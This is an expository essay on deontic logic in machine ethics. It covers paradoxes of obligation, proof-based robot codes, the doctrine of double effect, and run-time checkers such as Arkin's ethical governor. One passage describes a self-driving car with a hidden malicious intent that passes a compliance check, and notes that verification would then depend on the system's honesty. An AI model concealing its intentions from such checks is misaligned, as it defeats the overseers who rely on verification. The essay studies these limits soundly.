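Some theorems of this logic are odd. In one example, known as Ross's paradox, a robot that ought to give the drug also ought to give it or pour it down the sink. This follows from the second rule and A2, because "the robot gives the drug" implies "the robot gives the drug or pours it down the sink". A robot that pours the drug away violates the original obligation but fulfils the derived one, which nobody wrote. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, point out that such by-products make it impossible to count the obligations an agent has fulfilled or violated.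 In their own logic, an obligation to do one thing or another holds only if at least one of the two is itself obligatory.

### Agents and actions

In standard deontic logic, the obligation operator O applies to states of affairs, so "It is obligatory that the patient has her drug by eight" doesn't determine who should bring it. Two robots on the same ward could both have this formula, and neither could prove from it that the job is its own.

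Isaac Asimov's First Law of robotics, from a 1942 short story, forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The nearest formula in standard deontic logic is O¬h, "it is obligatory that no human being comes to harm". This formula doesn't mention the robot, so an injury violates it equally whether the robot drops a patient or the patient trips while the robot is in another building.

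Bringsjord and colleagues therefore turned to a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "agent x sees to it that p" and another for "x ought to see to it that p". With Oₓ for the second operator, they translate the First Law roughly as follows:

∀x ∀y ∀p ( (Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Oₓ ¬p) )

In English, if x is a robot, y is a human being and p is a state of affairs that injures y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. The formula covers inaction too, because a robot that stands by while p comes about has not seen to it that p does not obtain. It quantifies over states of affairs, which takes it beyond the logic Bringsjord and colleagues used for their hospital example.

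The formula is probably too strong. It makes every robot responsible for preventing every injury to every human being, including injuries it cannot prevent. If a surgeon's incision counts as injurious, a robot in the operating theatre ought to stop the operation. The programmers could restrict the rule to injuries the robot can prevent and to harms that no greater benefit outweighs, but they would be adding conditions that Asimov's sentence doesn't contain.

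### Chisholm's paradox

A ward code also needs rules for when somebody has already broken a rule. For example, a nurse ought to give a patient an antibiotic at six, and if the nurse hasn't, the robot ought to tell the doctor. The robot's duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises because someone has violated another obligation.

Bringsjord and colleagues listed such cases among the main threats to their own method. The permissible-only condition and the obligation condition rule out wrongdoing by the robot, but they don't cover what it should do after something has gone wrong. Even if robots never fail in their duties, the people they work with will. The robot may also need rules for responding to its own mistakes, such as giving an overdose because a nurse didn't record an earlier dose.

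The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot represent some of these cases. In the version by Bringsjord and colleagues, Jones is a surgeon, s means he performs a lifesaving operation, and t means he tells the patient he will perform it.

1. Os. Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient he will.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient he will.
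4. ¬s. He doesn't operate.
5. Os → Ot, from line 2 by A2.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by A3.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, though the first four lines describe something that could easily happen in a hospital.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes some quick repairs and explains why few people accept them. One is to rewrite line 3 in the same form as line 2, giving O(¬s → ¬t). This removes the contradiction, but the new formula already follows from line 1. If Jones operates in every ideal situation, then "if he doesn't operate, then X" is true in all of them, whatever X is. O(¬s → t) therefore follows too, so the rule gives no guidance about what to tell the patient.

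Another repair is to drop A3, so that Ot and O¬t can both be true. But t and ¬t together imply everything, so by A2 everything becomes both obligatory and forbidden. Since "permissible" means "not forbidden", nothing is permissible, and a robot that waited for a proof of permission would never act.

### Conditional obligations and rules with exceptions

A more promising approach is dyadic deontic logic, in which O(q/p) means that q is obligatory given p. Jones's rules become O(s/⊤), O(t/s) and O(¬t/¬s). The first rule holds unconditionally because ⊤ is trivially true.

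The robot's conclusions then depend on when it may detach an obligation, that is, move from O(q/p) (q is obligatory given p) to the plain conclusion that q is obligatory. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a system in 2002 with two kinds of plain obligation. An actual obligation depends on what is fixed given the agents' decisions, and an ideal obligation depends on what would be fixed whatever they decided. If a surgeon has decided not to operate, he is actually obliged not to tell the patient that he will, and ideally obliged to operate and to tell the patient. These conclusions use different operators, so they don't contradict each other.

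It is then unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. The two kinds can't both guide it, because Jones can't both tell the patient and not tell him. If actual obligations guide action, Jones can escape his duty to operate just by deciding not to, even while there is time to change his mind. A robot assistant that followed only actual obligations would help him keep quiet and have no reason to remind him about the operation. The engineers could treat his failure as settled only once it is too late to operate, but then the robot has to know when that is. The dyadic form doesn't remove the difficulty by itself either. Van der Torre and Tan analysed contrary-to-duty paradoxes that arise within dyadic logics, depending on which inferences those logics allow.

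Another approach uses defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold only in the absence of contrary information. Daniel Bonevac applied such rules to contrary-to-duty cases in 1998. In his system, the rules about Jones support two conclusions, that he ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. A conclusion based on what Jones has in fact done takes precedence over one based only on what he ought to do, so the system keeps only the conclusion that he ought not to tell the patient.

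The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* objects that this blurs the difference between violating an obligation and overriding it. An emergency may override Jones's duty to have lunch with a friend. But nothing has overridden his duty to operate and tell the patient, which he has simply neglected. On Bonevac's account, the duty to tell the patient can't be derived, so an incident log based on these rules would record Jones's failure to operate but not his failure to tell the patient.

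Defeasible rules also weaken what a proof can guarantee. Soldà and colleagues give the rule that someone who tests positive for an infection must stay in quarantine until a negative test, unless explicitly permitted to do otherwise. Another rule permits leaving during an emergency. A program given only the positive test concludes that the person must stay in, but withdraws this conclusion if the emergency is added. In standard deontic logic, a new fact never removes a conclusion. With defeasible rules, a proof is only as reliable as the robot's information about exceptions, so its world model must also cover them.

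### Codes that contradict themselves

In classical logic, a robot that can prove a contradiction can prove in two more steps that smothering the patient is permissible. Suppose it can prove both A and ¬A, where A can be any statement. From A it follows that either A is true or smothering the patient is permissible, because "or" requires only one side to be true. ¬A rules out the first side, so smothering the patient is permissible.

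Both steps are valid, and a proof checker would accept them. The robot can prove Permissible(*a*) for every action *a*, so a guarantee that it acts only on proved permissions no longer rules out any action.

An obvious precaution is to check the code for consistency before installing it. A program called a model finder can do this by searching for a situation, however small, in which all the formulas are true together. If it finds one, the formulas can't lead to a contradiction. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used the model finder Nitpick to check their formal version of a moral theory. It found a model with one individual and two possible worlds, which showed that their axioms were consistent.

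However, a code can pass this check and still fail on the ward. Lines 1 to 3 of Chisholm's paradox are consistent, since they are all true if Jones operates and tells the patient. The contradiction arises only with the addition of line 4, a fact about Jones. Similarly, the robot can follow the rule that it must be at each patient's bedside at eight if there is one patient, but not if there are two in different rooms. The engineers therefore have to check the code together with the facts the robot might encounter. They could also have the robot repeat the check whenever its facts change, though with an expressive logic the check may not finish.

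Some logics allow norms to conflict. Soldà and colleagues weaken A3 so that the same act can be both obligatory and forbidden, provided the agent has already violated one of the two norms. Their first example is the gentle murder puzzle. Killing is forbidden, but anyone who kills ought to kill gently. Killing gently involves killing, so a murderer is both obliged to kill and forbidden to. This is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, but in the weakened logic it is an acceptable description of someone who has broken the prohibition.

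This helps less with a decision the agent has yet to make. Soldà and colleagues extend the quarantine example with two more rules. Someone who tests positive and is in quarantine must report the quarantine before testing negative, and nobody may report being in quarantine while breaking it. Suppose a man starts his quarantine, puts off the report, goes out, and is still out when his negative test arrives. He is now both obliged and forbidden to report. If the program has a record of whether he reported, it can identify which norm he violated. Without that record, the formulas are inconsistent at the point when he might want to know what to do. A robot in his position would need a rule about which norm takes priority, or a person to ask.

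### Codes with gaps

A code can also have too few rules. Suppose a patient asks the ward robot to open a window, and the code has no rule about windows. In standard deontic logic, opening the window is by definition either forbidden or permissible, but the robot may be unable to prove either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists such normative gaps among the things that the standard logic has trouble expressing.

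Soldà and colleagues distinguish two things people often call permission. A driver, for example, may have explicit evidence that parking somewhere is not forbidden, such as a sign allowing it, or may merely lack evidence that it is forbidden. Engineers can base a robot's default on either. A permissive default lets the robot do whatever it can't prove to be forbidden, while a restrictive default, which Bringsjord and colleagues favour, lets it do only what it can prove to be permissible.

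| Situation | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|
| The code has no rule about the act | The robot may act | The robot may not act |
| The prover runs out of time | The robot may act | The robot may not act |
| The formulas contradict each other | The robot may not act, because it can prove every prohibition | The robot may act, because it can prove every permission |

The restrictive default is safer in the first two rows. If the engineers forget to prohibit switching off a ventilator alarm, a robot with the permissive default may switch it off, while one with the restrictive default will leave it on. When there is a contradiction, the permissive default is safer. The engineers can cover all three rows by requiring a proof of permission and also searching for a proof of prohibition, which blocks the act if found. This handles a contradiction only if the search finds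 the proof of prohibition in time.

The restrictive default also makes the code much longer to write. Many human codes consist mostly of duties and prohibitions, and people assume that everything else is allowed. In standard deontic logic, A3 makes obligatory acts permissible, but a prohibition on one act doesn't usually make any other act provably permissible. A robot with the restrictive default and only a list of prohibitions could do almost nothing, so the engineers have to state permissions for ordinary acts like opening windows.

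They also need a permission for waiting, because a robot that can't prove any act permissible will wait, and some codes count waiting as an act. In Bringsjord and colleagues' approach, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults its human overseers, who can then use theorem provers and model finders to work out the answer. Waiting for that answer is sensible when the task involves windows, but less so when a patient has stopped breathing.

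### Formalising a whole theory

Most of these examples involve a handful of rules. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised an entire argument in moral theory, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's case for what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. According to this principle, anyone who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being, and is rationally committed to accepting that everyone else who acts for purposes has the same right. The argument starts from the point of view of a single agent:

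1. I act for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and purposes as well as individuals. They defined the operators of Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic within it, so that contrary-to-duty cases wouldn't produce contradictions, and added a treatment of the word "I". They then reconstructed the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks each step. The check takes less than a second on a laptop.

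Formalizing the argument exposed premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. One is that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be brought about. Step 5 follows from step 4 only with this premise, and critics are likely to object to it because it leads from what an agent values to what ought to happen. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof shows that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the listed premises. They did not set out to defend the theory.

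Another added premise is their definition of interference, on which somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible. This is enough for the proof, but it would be a bad rule for a hospital. If an incurable illness makes a patient's well-being impossible, the definition implies that somebody is interfering with it, and a robot using the formula might start looking for that person.

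Kornai suggested in 2014 that an AI system built to follow Gewirth's principle would always respect basic human rights. But the theorem doesn't determine whether waking a patient at five for a blood test interferes with her well-being. The engineers would still have to write a ward code and argue that it falls under the principle.

### Adding time

The formulas so far don't specify when anything happens. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) adds temporal operators to standard deontic logic. The most important are □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and 𝒰 for "until". In this logic, time is a single line of moments, each with its own set of ideal situations, so obligations can change from one moment to the next.

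Priya and Rao used this logic to specify fairness, which they define as not considering sensitive attributes when making decisions. One of their axioms is that an ethical system is always fair. Two others are that an unfair system is biased and that a biased system is not ethical. From these they prove that if a system is ever unfair, there is a time at which it isn't ethical:

◇¬Fair(x) → ◇¬Ethical(x)

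They then wrote properties for COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and for a system that predicts loan approvals, and checked them with an automated theorem prover. Both systems failed some of the fairness and non-discrimination properties and satisfied others. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) describes a similar use of deontic temporal logic, with requirements drawn from an ethics review, a data protection assessment and the EU AI Act.

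Some of Priya and Rao's results depend on an optimistic axiom that a system that keeps learning from new data will eventually be free of bias, both in training and in use. They then prove that if such a system is biased in training, it will eventually be unbiased in use. This follows immediately from the axiom, but the axiom is false for a system whose new data are as skewed as the old.

"Eventually" is also a weak word for a duty. If a robot ought eventually to give a patient her painkiller, it can put this off every hour for a week and never reach a moment at which it has definitely failed. Practical rules need deadlines, and Soldà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obligation:

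- A punctual obligation applies at once. If the alarm sounds, the robot must call a nurse.
- A maintenance obligation applies at every moment until some event. The robot must keep the bed rail up until the sedative wears off, and can violate this repeatedly.
- An achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once before a deadline. The robot must bring the painkiller by eight, and violates this only if eight o'clock comes and it hasn't.

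Their logic can also cancel an obligation before its deadline. In the quarantine example, the end of a lockdown cancels the duties to stay in and to report. On the ward, the duty to bring a painkiller by eight should lapse if the doctor withdraws the prescription at seven.

### Errors of translation

Louise Dennis calls the work of describing consequences, intentions and rules so that a machine can reason about them ethically "ethical knowledge engineering". In the paper by Nallur and colleagues, she argues that this work can introduce errors even when the reasoning is correct. Her example is the smart home that wouldn't turn on its lights for an evacuation, which came from a real problem in her research. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives a simplified version of the model.

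The model contains a few common-sense facts about cause and effect. If the house turns on the lights, the lights are on. People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight. If the house attempts an evacuation and people can see, they leave. If they leave, they are safe. The engineers gave people being safe a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, to represent the electricity they use. They also recorded the lights being on as an intended consequence of turning them on.

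Suppose there is a fire at night. Evacuating has a value of 10 and turning on the lights has a value of −1, so doing both has a total value of 9. The principle of double effect nevertheless forbids the house from turning on the lights. It rules out intending a harm or using one as a means to something good, and anything with a negative value counts as a harm. Here the lights being on is both intended and the means by which people get out.

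Attempting the evacuation in the dark doesn't work either. Nobody can see to leave, so the total value is 0. The principle requires a positive total, so the house doesn't evacuate anyone.

The house would still refuse even if the lights had a value of only −0.001, because the two prohibitions depend only on whether the value is negative. Deleting the record that the lights are intended would not be enough either, because they would still be a harmful means. Setting their value to 0 would remove the problem, but the house would then have no reason to save electricity on ordinary evenings.

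The developers couldn't at first agree on a solution, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on. The lights help people escape, but the electricity bill doesn't, so the harm is no longer a means to the good. A more general difficulty is that the principle depends on what the machine intends, and Dennis doubts that anyone has a philosophically satisfactory formal account of the difference between a machine intending an outcome and merely foreseeing it.

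Dennis and Fisher use the smart home as a counterexample to some researchers' argument that a system needs no further verification if the people affected can read and approve its values and priorities. Each line of the model looks reasonable on its own, since lights do use electricity and people do need to see in order to leave. The error appears only when someone works out what the lines and the principle together imply. Even the developers missed it, because they hadn't fully grasped the principle's conditions.

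Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking the formal code against specific scenarios as well as checking that the program applies the ethical theory correctly. They tried to verify that the smart home always chooses to evacuate when there is a fire, day or night. An engineer who considered only daytime fires could easily have missed the fault, because people can see without the lights in daylight.

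## Acting only when permission is proved

Under the restrictive default, a robot acts only if it has a proof that the act is permissible. Otherwise, it stops and consults its overseers. In the 2006 design by Bringsjord and colleagues, the robot reasons with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, and the overseers take over when the prover can't determine whether the act is permissible.

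The overseers therefore have to be able to follow the proofs. Many provers use resolution, which breaks formulas into small pieces and combines them until a contradiction appears. Few people can read the resulting proofs. Bringsjord and colleagues preferred natural deduction, in which a proof proceeds much as a mathematician would argue, by supposing something, working out what follows, and then dropping the supposition.

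Ethical codes also refer to what people know, believe and intend, which ordinary provers handle badly. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives the example of an agent who knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Moe in fact owns the knife. A prover that treats "knows" like any other predicate can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction.

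The group wrote its own prover, ShadowProver, to avoid this. The program replaces each statement about belief or obligation with a single opaque symbol, so that nothing inside the statement can change, and passes the result to an ordinary prover (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, 2019). If the ordinary prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies special rules for belief and obligation, adds the conclusions to its formulas and tries again. It returns "fail" when it has nothing new to add.

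"Fail" doesn't mean that the action is forbidden, since the engineers may have left out a fact. In 2019 the group also had not yet proved that the algorithm was sound, meaning that it proves only what follows, and complete, meaning that it finds a proof whenever there is one. Soundness matters more for the permissible-only condition, because an unsound prover could let the robot do something forbidden, while an incomplete one makes it consult people too often.

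### The cost of waiting for an answer

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated their method with two robots on night duty in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a woman on life support who is expected to regain her strength gradually. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain, who needs very expensive medication.

If R1 suspends its behaviour, the life support keeps running and the woman is probably fine, but if R2 does, nobody brings its patient's medication. Suppose a dose of pain relief is due at eight, and R2 asks its overseers at five to eight whether it may give the dose. If they take twenty minutes to answer, the patient goes without pain relief for a quarter of an hour while R2 waits.

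Engineers can reduce the harm by choosing a fallback for each task, such as calling a nurse, and proving in advance that the fallback is permissible. They could also have R2 start looking for a proof an hour before the dose is due. Either way, a guarantee that R2 does its duty on time also requires an assumption about how long the prover and the overseers take.

### Two robots and four codes

Each robot in the example can do something most people would find appalling. R1 can end the woman's life support without human authorisation so that her organs go to five people who will soon die without them. R2 can delay its patient's pain medication to save the hospital money.

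Bringsjord and colleagues consider four codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J\* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and covers R2, and O\* extends it to R1.

| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to |
|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | (no rule) |
| J\* | end life support | delay the medication |
| O | (no rule) | not delay the medication |
| O\* | not end life support | not delay the medication |

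They then label the four possible outcomes. A plus sign marks a good outcome, a minus sign marks a bad one, and exclamation marks make either stronger. They don't use numbers, to avoid suggesting that the labels measure utility.

| | R2 gives the medication on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

Finally, they ask of each code whether it is possible to prove that the outcome will be +!!:

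- **J: no.** R1 ends life support, so the outcome is −! or −!!, depending on R2.
- **J\*: no.** R1 ends life support and R2 delays the medication, so the outcome is −!!.
- **O: no.** R2 gives the medication, but the code has no rule for R1, so the outcome could be +!! or −!.
- **O\*: yes.** R1 keeps life support on and R2 gives the medication.

A "no" can therefore mean that a code rules out the best outcome, as J does, or only that the code does not guarantee that outcome, as with O. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the overseers should put O\* in force, and that neither robot can then do anything wrong.

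These queries compare whole codes before the robots start work. During the night, the robots' provers would instead have to prove that a particular act is permissible at a particular moment.

### From "ought" to "does"

The codes contain only statements about what the robots ought to do, whereas the outcomes depend on what they actually do. Bringsjord and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the robots meet all "stringent obligations". Writing Oₓ for "x ought to see to it that" and Δₓ for "x sees to it that", the assumption is:

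OₓOₓp → Δₓp

The premise contains "ought" twice, which Bringsjord and colleagues regard as a more demanding kind of obligation. You may be obliged to arrive at a meeting on time, but the obligation is more severe if you are also obliged to see to it that you have this obligation. O\* contains only single oughts, so the proof also needs a step from Oₓp to OₓOₓp before the premise can apply to it.

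The example uses John Horty's logic, whose semantics allows this step. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives the definitions. At any moment an agent can choose among actions, each of which leaves some possible futures open. One action dominates another if, roughly, it does better whatever the other agents do. An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that p if p is true in every future that the optimal actions leave open.

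Which actions are optimal depends on the situation and not on which action the agent then chooses. If R1 ought to keep life support on, this is therefore true in every future still open to R1, including all those that its optimal actions leave open. By the definition, R1 then ought to see to it that it ought to keep life support on. With r for R1 and e for "life support ends", the proof goes:

1. Oᵣ¬e, from O\*.
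2. OᵣOᵣ¬e, from line 1, because obligations don't depend on the agent's choice.
3. Δᵣ¬e, from line 2 by the assumption about stringent obligations.

The same steps work for any other obligation. Line 2 also implies line 1 in this semantics, so the doubled obligation is no more demanding than the single one. The assumption therefore amounts to the robots doing everything they ought to do, which is essentially the obligation condition that the method was meant to establish.

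Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that the assumption has the same form as a theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary (◇□p → □p). But the theorem has the same operator, □, in its premise and its conclusion, whereas the assumption goes from "ought" to "does".

An example from Shea-Blymyer shows that the logic does not guarantee this change. The owner of a holiday cottage can build no fence (value 9), a white fence (value 8) or a fence of another colour (value 7). The owner ought to build no fence, and so also has the doubled obligation, but can still build one. Engineers have to examine R1's program to show that R1 would not do the equivalent, because they can't prove it from the logic of obligation.

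Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, rebuilt the example in standard deontic logic without the assumption about stringent obligations. They also assumed that the rules linking acts to outcomes hold in all ideal situations as well as the actual one. They used the theorem prover Hyper to check whether O\* could be in force while some outcome other than +!! was permissible. Hyper took 2.596 seconds to show that it couldn't, and Pellet, another reasoning program, took 2.548 seconds.

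Furbach and colleagues' result shows that the best outcome holds in every ideal situation, meaning that it ought to come about. They describe the result as showing that O\* ensures the best outcome, but all of their formulas could still be true if R1 malfunctioned and ended life support.

### Where the ranking comes from

O\* is the winning code because it leads to the outcome labelled +!!. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote the labels themselves and included them among the premises. They say only that the top one is "what is desired, obviously".

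Suppose an administrator who cares mostly about the five people waiting for organs and the hospital's budget gives +!! to the outcome in which R1 ends life support and R2 delays the medication. The same four queries now return "yes" for J\* and "no" for the other codes, and the proof is just as valid. The five people don't appear in the ranking, and the remaining labels make no difference because no query uses them.

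Most readers will agree with the original ranking, but their agreement comes from their moral views, not from the prover. The selection procedure is also less neutral between ethical theories than it looks, even though the labels leave open how to measure outcomes. It chooses a code by its results, as rule utilitarians do, whereas a strict deontologist would choose O\* because killing the patient is wrong, whatever the outcome.

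Olson (2026) observes in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that many approaches in machine ethics supply the ethics this way, by encoding human moral intuitions as axioms about actions, such as "do not harm". Olson instead bases a logic on Kant's formula of the universal law, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

### Double effect, clause by clause

The group later formalised a much richer principle, the doctrine of double effect. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, an agent's action complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

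1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set threshold.
3. The agent intends the good effects (3a) and none of the bad ones (3b).
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

Clause 3a requires the agent to intend only good effects in the informal version, but at least one good effect in the formal version. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left clause 5 for future work because reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different is computationally hard.

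They tested the other clauses on two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him.

Each death has a value of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. Two people die if the agent does nothing and one dies if it acts, so counting each death once, either action gains 1 and satisfies clause 2. The background formulas also include a duty to save the two people. Under a rule of the logic, an agent that has a duty and believes it has that duty intends to fulfil it, which satisfies clause 3a. Ideally, the agent would derive the duty from something more basic, but here the duty is supplied by hand.

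Clause 4 separates the two actions. To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people and things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still occurs. Switching the trolley still saves the two when the third person is removed, so his death is a side effect. Pushing can't save them without him, so in that case his death is a means. The program therefore allows switching and rejects pushing, as the doctrine requires.

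The computations were quick. Each simulation took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, and checking clauses 1 and 3 took 0.57 seconds for both versions together. Checking clause 4 took 0.49 seconds for switching and 0.055 seconds for pushing. But these scenarios had only 39 and 38 formulas. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a working robot might need up to four million, about 100,000 times as many. They thought provers could already handle that number, though the trolley timings are not much evidence either way.

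Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that the test for means becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. This would matter in hospitals, where both effects usually involve the same patient. Suppose morphine relieves a patient's pain but makes her drowsy, and the engineers have recorded drowsiness as harmful. If the program deletes every formula that mentions her, it can no longer derive the pain relief. It would then probably classify the drowsiness as a means to the pain relief and reject the dose, even though drowsiness is clearly a side effect.

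Clause 3b has the opposite problem. Clause 4 requires a proof that the harm isn't a means, but clause 3b requires only that there is no proof that the agent intends the harm. Missing records of the agent's intentions therefore make clause 3b easier to satisfy. A robot that acts only when permission is proved would still be relying partly on a failure to prove intent.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and meant to do it, so its action violates the doctrine, though the other car's identical action complies. If the engineers have no record of that intention, the malicious car also passes clause 3b. They accept that nobody can verify compliance in a system whose intentions are hidden. One could ask such a system what it intends, but verification would then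 depend on its honesty.

The version in the 2019 paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues depends more on what the agent believes. The agent has to believe that the action isn't forbidden and that it does enough good, so a robot with false beliefs can meet both conditions while doing great harm. This version also allows self-sacrifice, by letting an agent use a harm as a means if it knows the harm falls only on itself.

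### Locking a gun

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the doctrine of double effect to an AI system that can lock guns. In the first simulation, a man is about to shoot innocent people. The AI proves that this is forbidden, fails to prove that double effect makes an exception, and locks the gun. In the second, police shoot the attacker to save four officers. The AI proves that double effect permits this and leaves the gun unlocked. On a laptop, the first proof took less than a second and the second took three seconds.

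The prover needed a formula for why killing is wrong. The authors' answer is that killing someone cuts off any chance of reaching the goals that person has. They define preventing someone from achieving a goal by four conditions:

- the agent knows that the other person wants and intends to achieve the goal;
- the agent knows that the person intends to do something that will achieve it unless the agent interferes;
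- the agent knows that its own action will block the goal;
- the agent performs the action.

Three of the definition's four conditions are about knowledge. A man who fires blindly through a wall may not know what the people behind it want, or even that they are there, so the definition doesn't cover him. It covers the AI that locks the gun, because the AI knowingly stops the attacker from achieving his goal. The paper's main prohibition is on preventing other humans from achieving their goals unless double effect overrides it, so as stated, locking the gun needs its own justification.

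The verdict about the police is also less secure than it looks. If the program applied the 2017 test for means, it would delete every formula that mentions the attacker, which would also remove the threat. The four officers would then survive, so his death would count as a side effect, even though the police save the officers by shooting him. Many people will accept the verdict, but this would be a poor reason for it.

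Bringsjord and colleagues call both simulations "confessedly simple" and use them to argue that the idea is feasible. The simulations show that a prover can get from formulas of this kind to a verdict within seconds, but not that the AI could obtain the formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues require the AI to be able to find out what the person holding the gun intends, which is difficult even for people who know him well.

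Here too, a failed proof can lead to harm. If the AI can't prove that a woman is defending herself, it keeps her gun locked while somebody attacks her. Even a correct proof may come too late if the gun stays locked for the three seconds the proof takes.

### Ethical by construction

In the 2023 paper by Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that formal guarantees are readily available for a robot built by their Four Steps. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes the result as a machine that people can formally verify "to always act in accordance with an ethical theory". Louise Dennis, in her part of the 2023 paper, argues that the inputs to such a system still need validation, even though the system may seem to need none because it is "ethical by construction". The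 smart home that wouldn't turn on its lights illustrates why.

The group's own account of checking supports her. The checker compares every inference in a proof with a list of permitted patterns. In Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's example, one pattern allows the robot to infer from a human's command that it is obliged to perform the commanded action. The checker can confirm that the robot applied this pattern correctly, but not that the robot heard the command correctly or that this person's commands ought to create obligations.

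The phrase is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. If the prover is sound and the robot acts only on its proofs, the robot's decisions fit the formalised code by construction. The code can still be disputed, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu note that Confucian ethics rejects double effect.

The paper on argument adjudication also treats establishing the facts as a serious problem. It considers a machine that has to solve an ethical problem using reports from other machines. One may report that something is the case, another that it isn't, and a third that neither claim should be believed. Bringsjord and colleagues call such contradictions "a virtual guarantee", and they designed a program that weighs the competing arguments and recommends a decision to humans. A checker can confirm that the program followed its rules for weighing the arguments, but can't determine which machine was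 right.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu look forward to a time when society allows only formally verified AI systems to take certain ethically significant actions. If Dennis is right, as she seems to be, such a law would also have to require someone to validate what people put into the systems. She suggests combining formal methods with testing and benchmark cases.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues, in which a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The test covers only the dilemmas that somebody thought to include, and the ethicist may be wrong. But it tests the code, its formalisation and the world model together, and it would probably catch the morphine error, because hardly any ethicist would withhold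 pain relief just because it makes the patient drowsy.

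## Checking a robot's actions while it runs

A robot can also follow an ethical code through run-time enforcement. An ordinary planner, which may contain no ethics, proposes an action, and a separate program, the checker, compares it with the formalised code and then allows, blocks or replaces it. If the checker is correct and the motors respond only to its output, engineers can guarantee that the robot's decisions fit the code without proving anything about the planner.

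### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe an early and influential checker for military robots in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. It sits between the robot's controller and its actuators and examines every proposal to use lethal force. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

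For their code they used the laws of war, together with the rules of engagement for each mission. The governor stores these as a list of constraints, each of which either prohibits lethal force or makes it obligatory. A constraint has a description in English, a record of where it comes from, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula. The formula for the prohibition on attacking cultural property is:

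TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The governor allows an attack only if it passes four tests:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No active prohibition applies.
3. At least one active obligation applies.
4. Some weapon and release position would keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings acceptable, given the military importance of the target.

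If the attack fails a test, the governor blocks it, and the robot carries on with its mission.

The third test makes the governor stricter than the permissible-only condition, because force has to be obligatory as well as permissible. The second test is more lenient than it looks, because a prohibition applies only if the governor has evidence that its formula is true. For example, a prohibition on firing at people in cemeteries doesn't protect people in a cemetery that is missing from the map. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would be able to identify targets accurately in battle.

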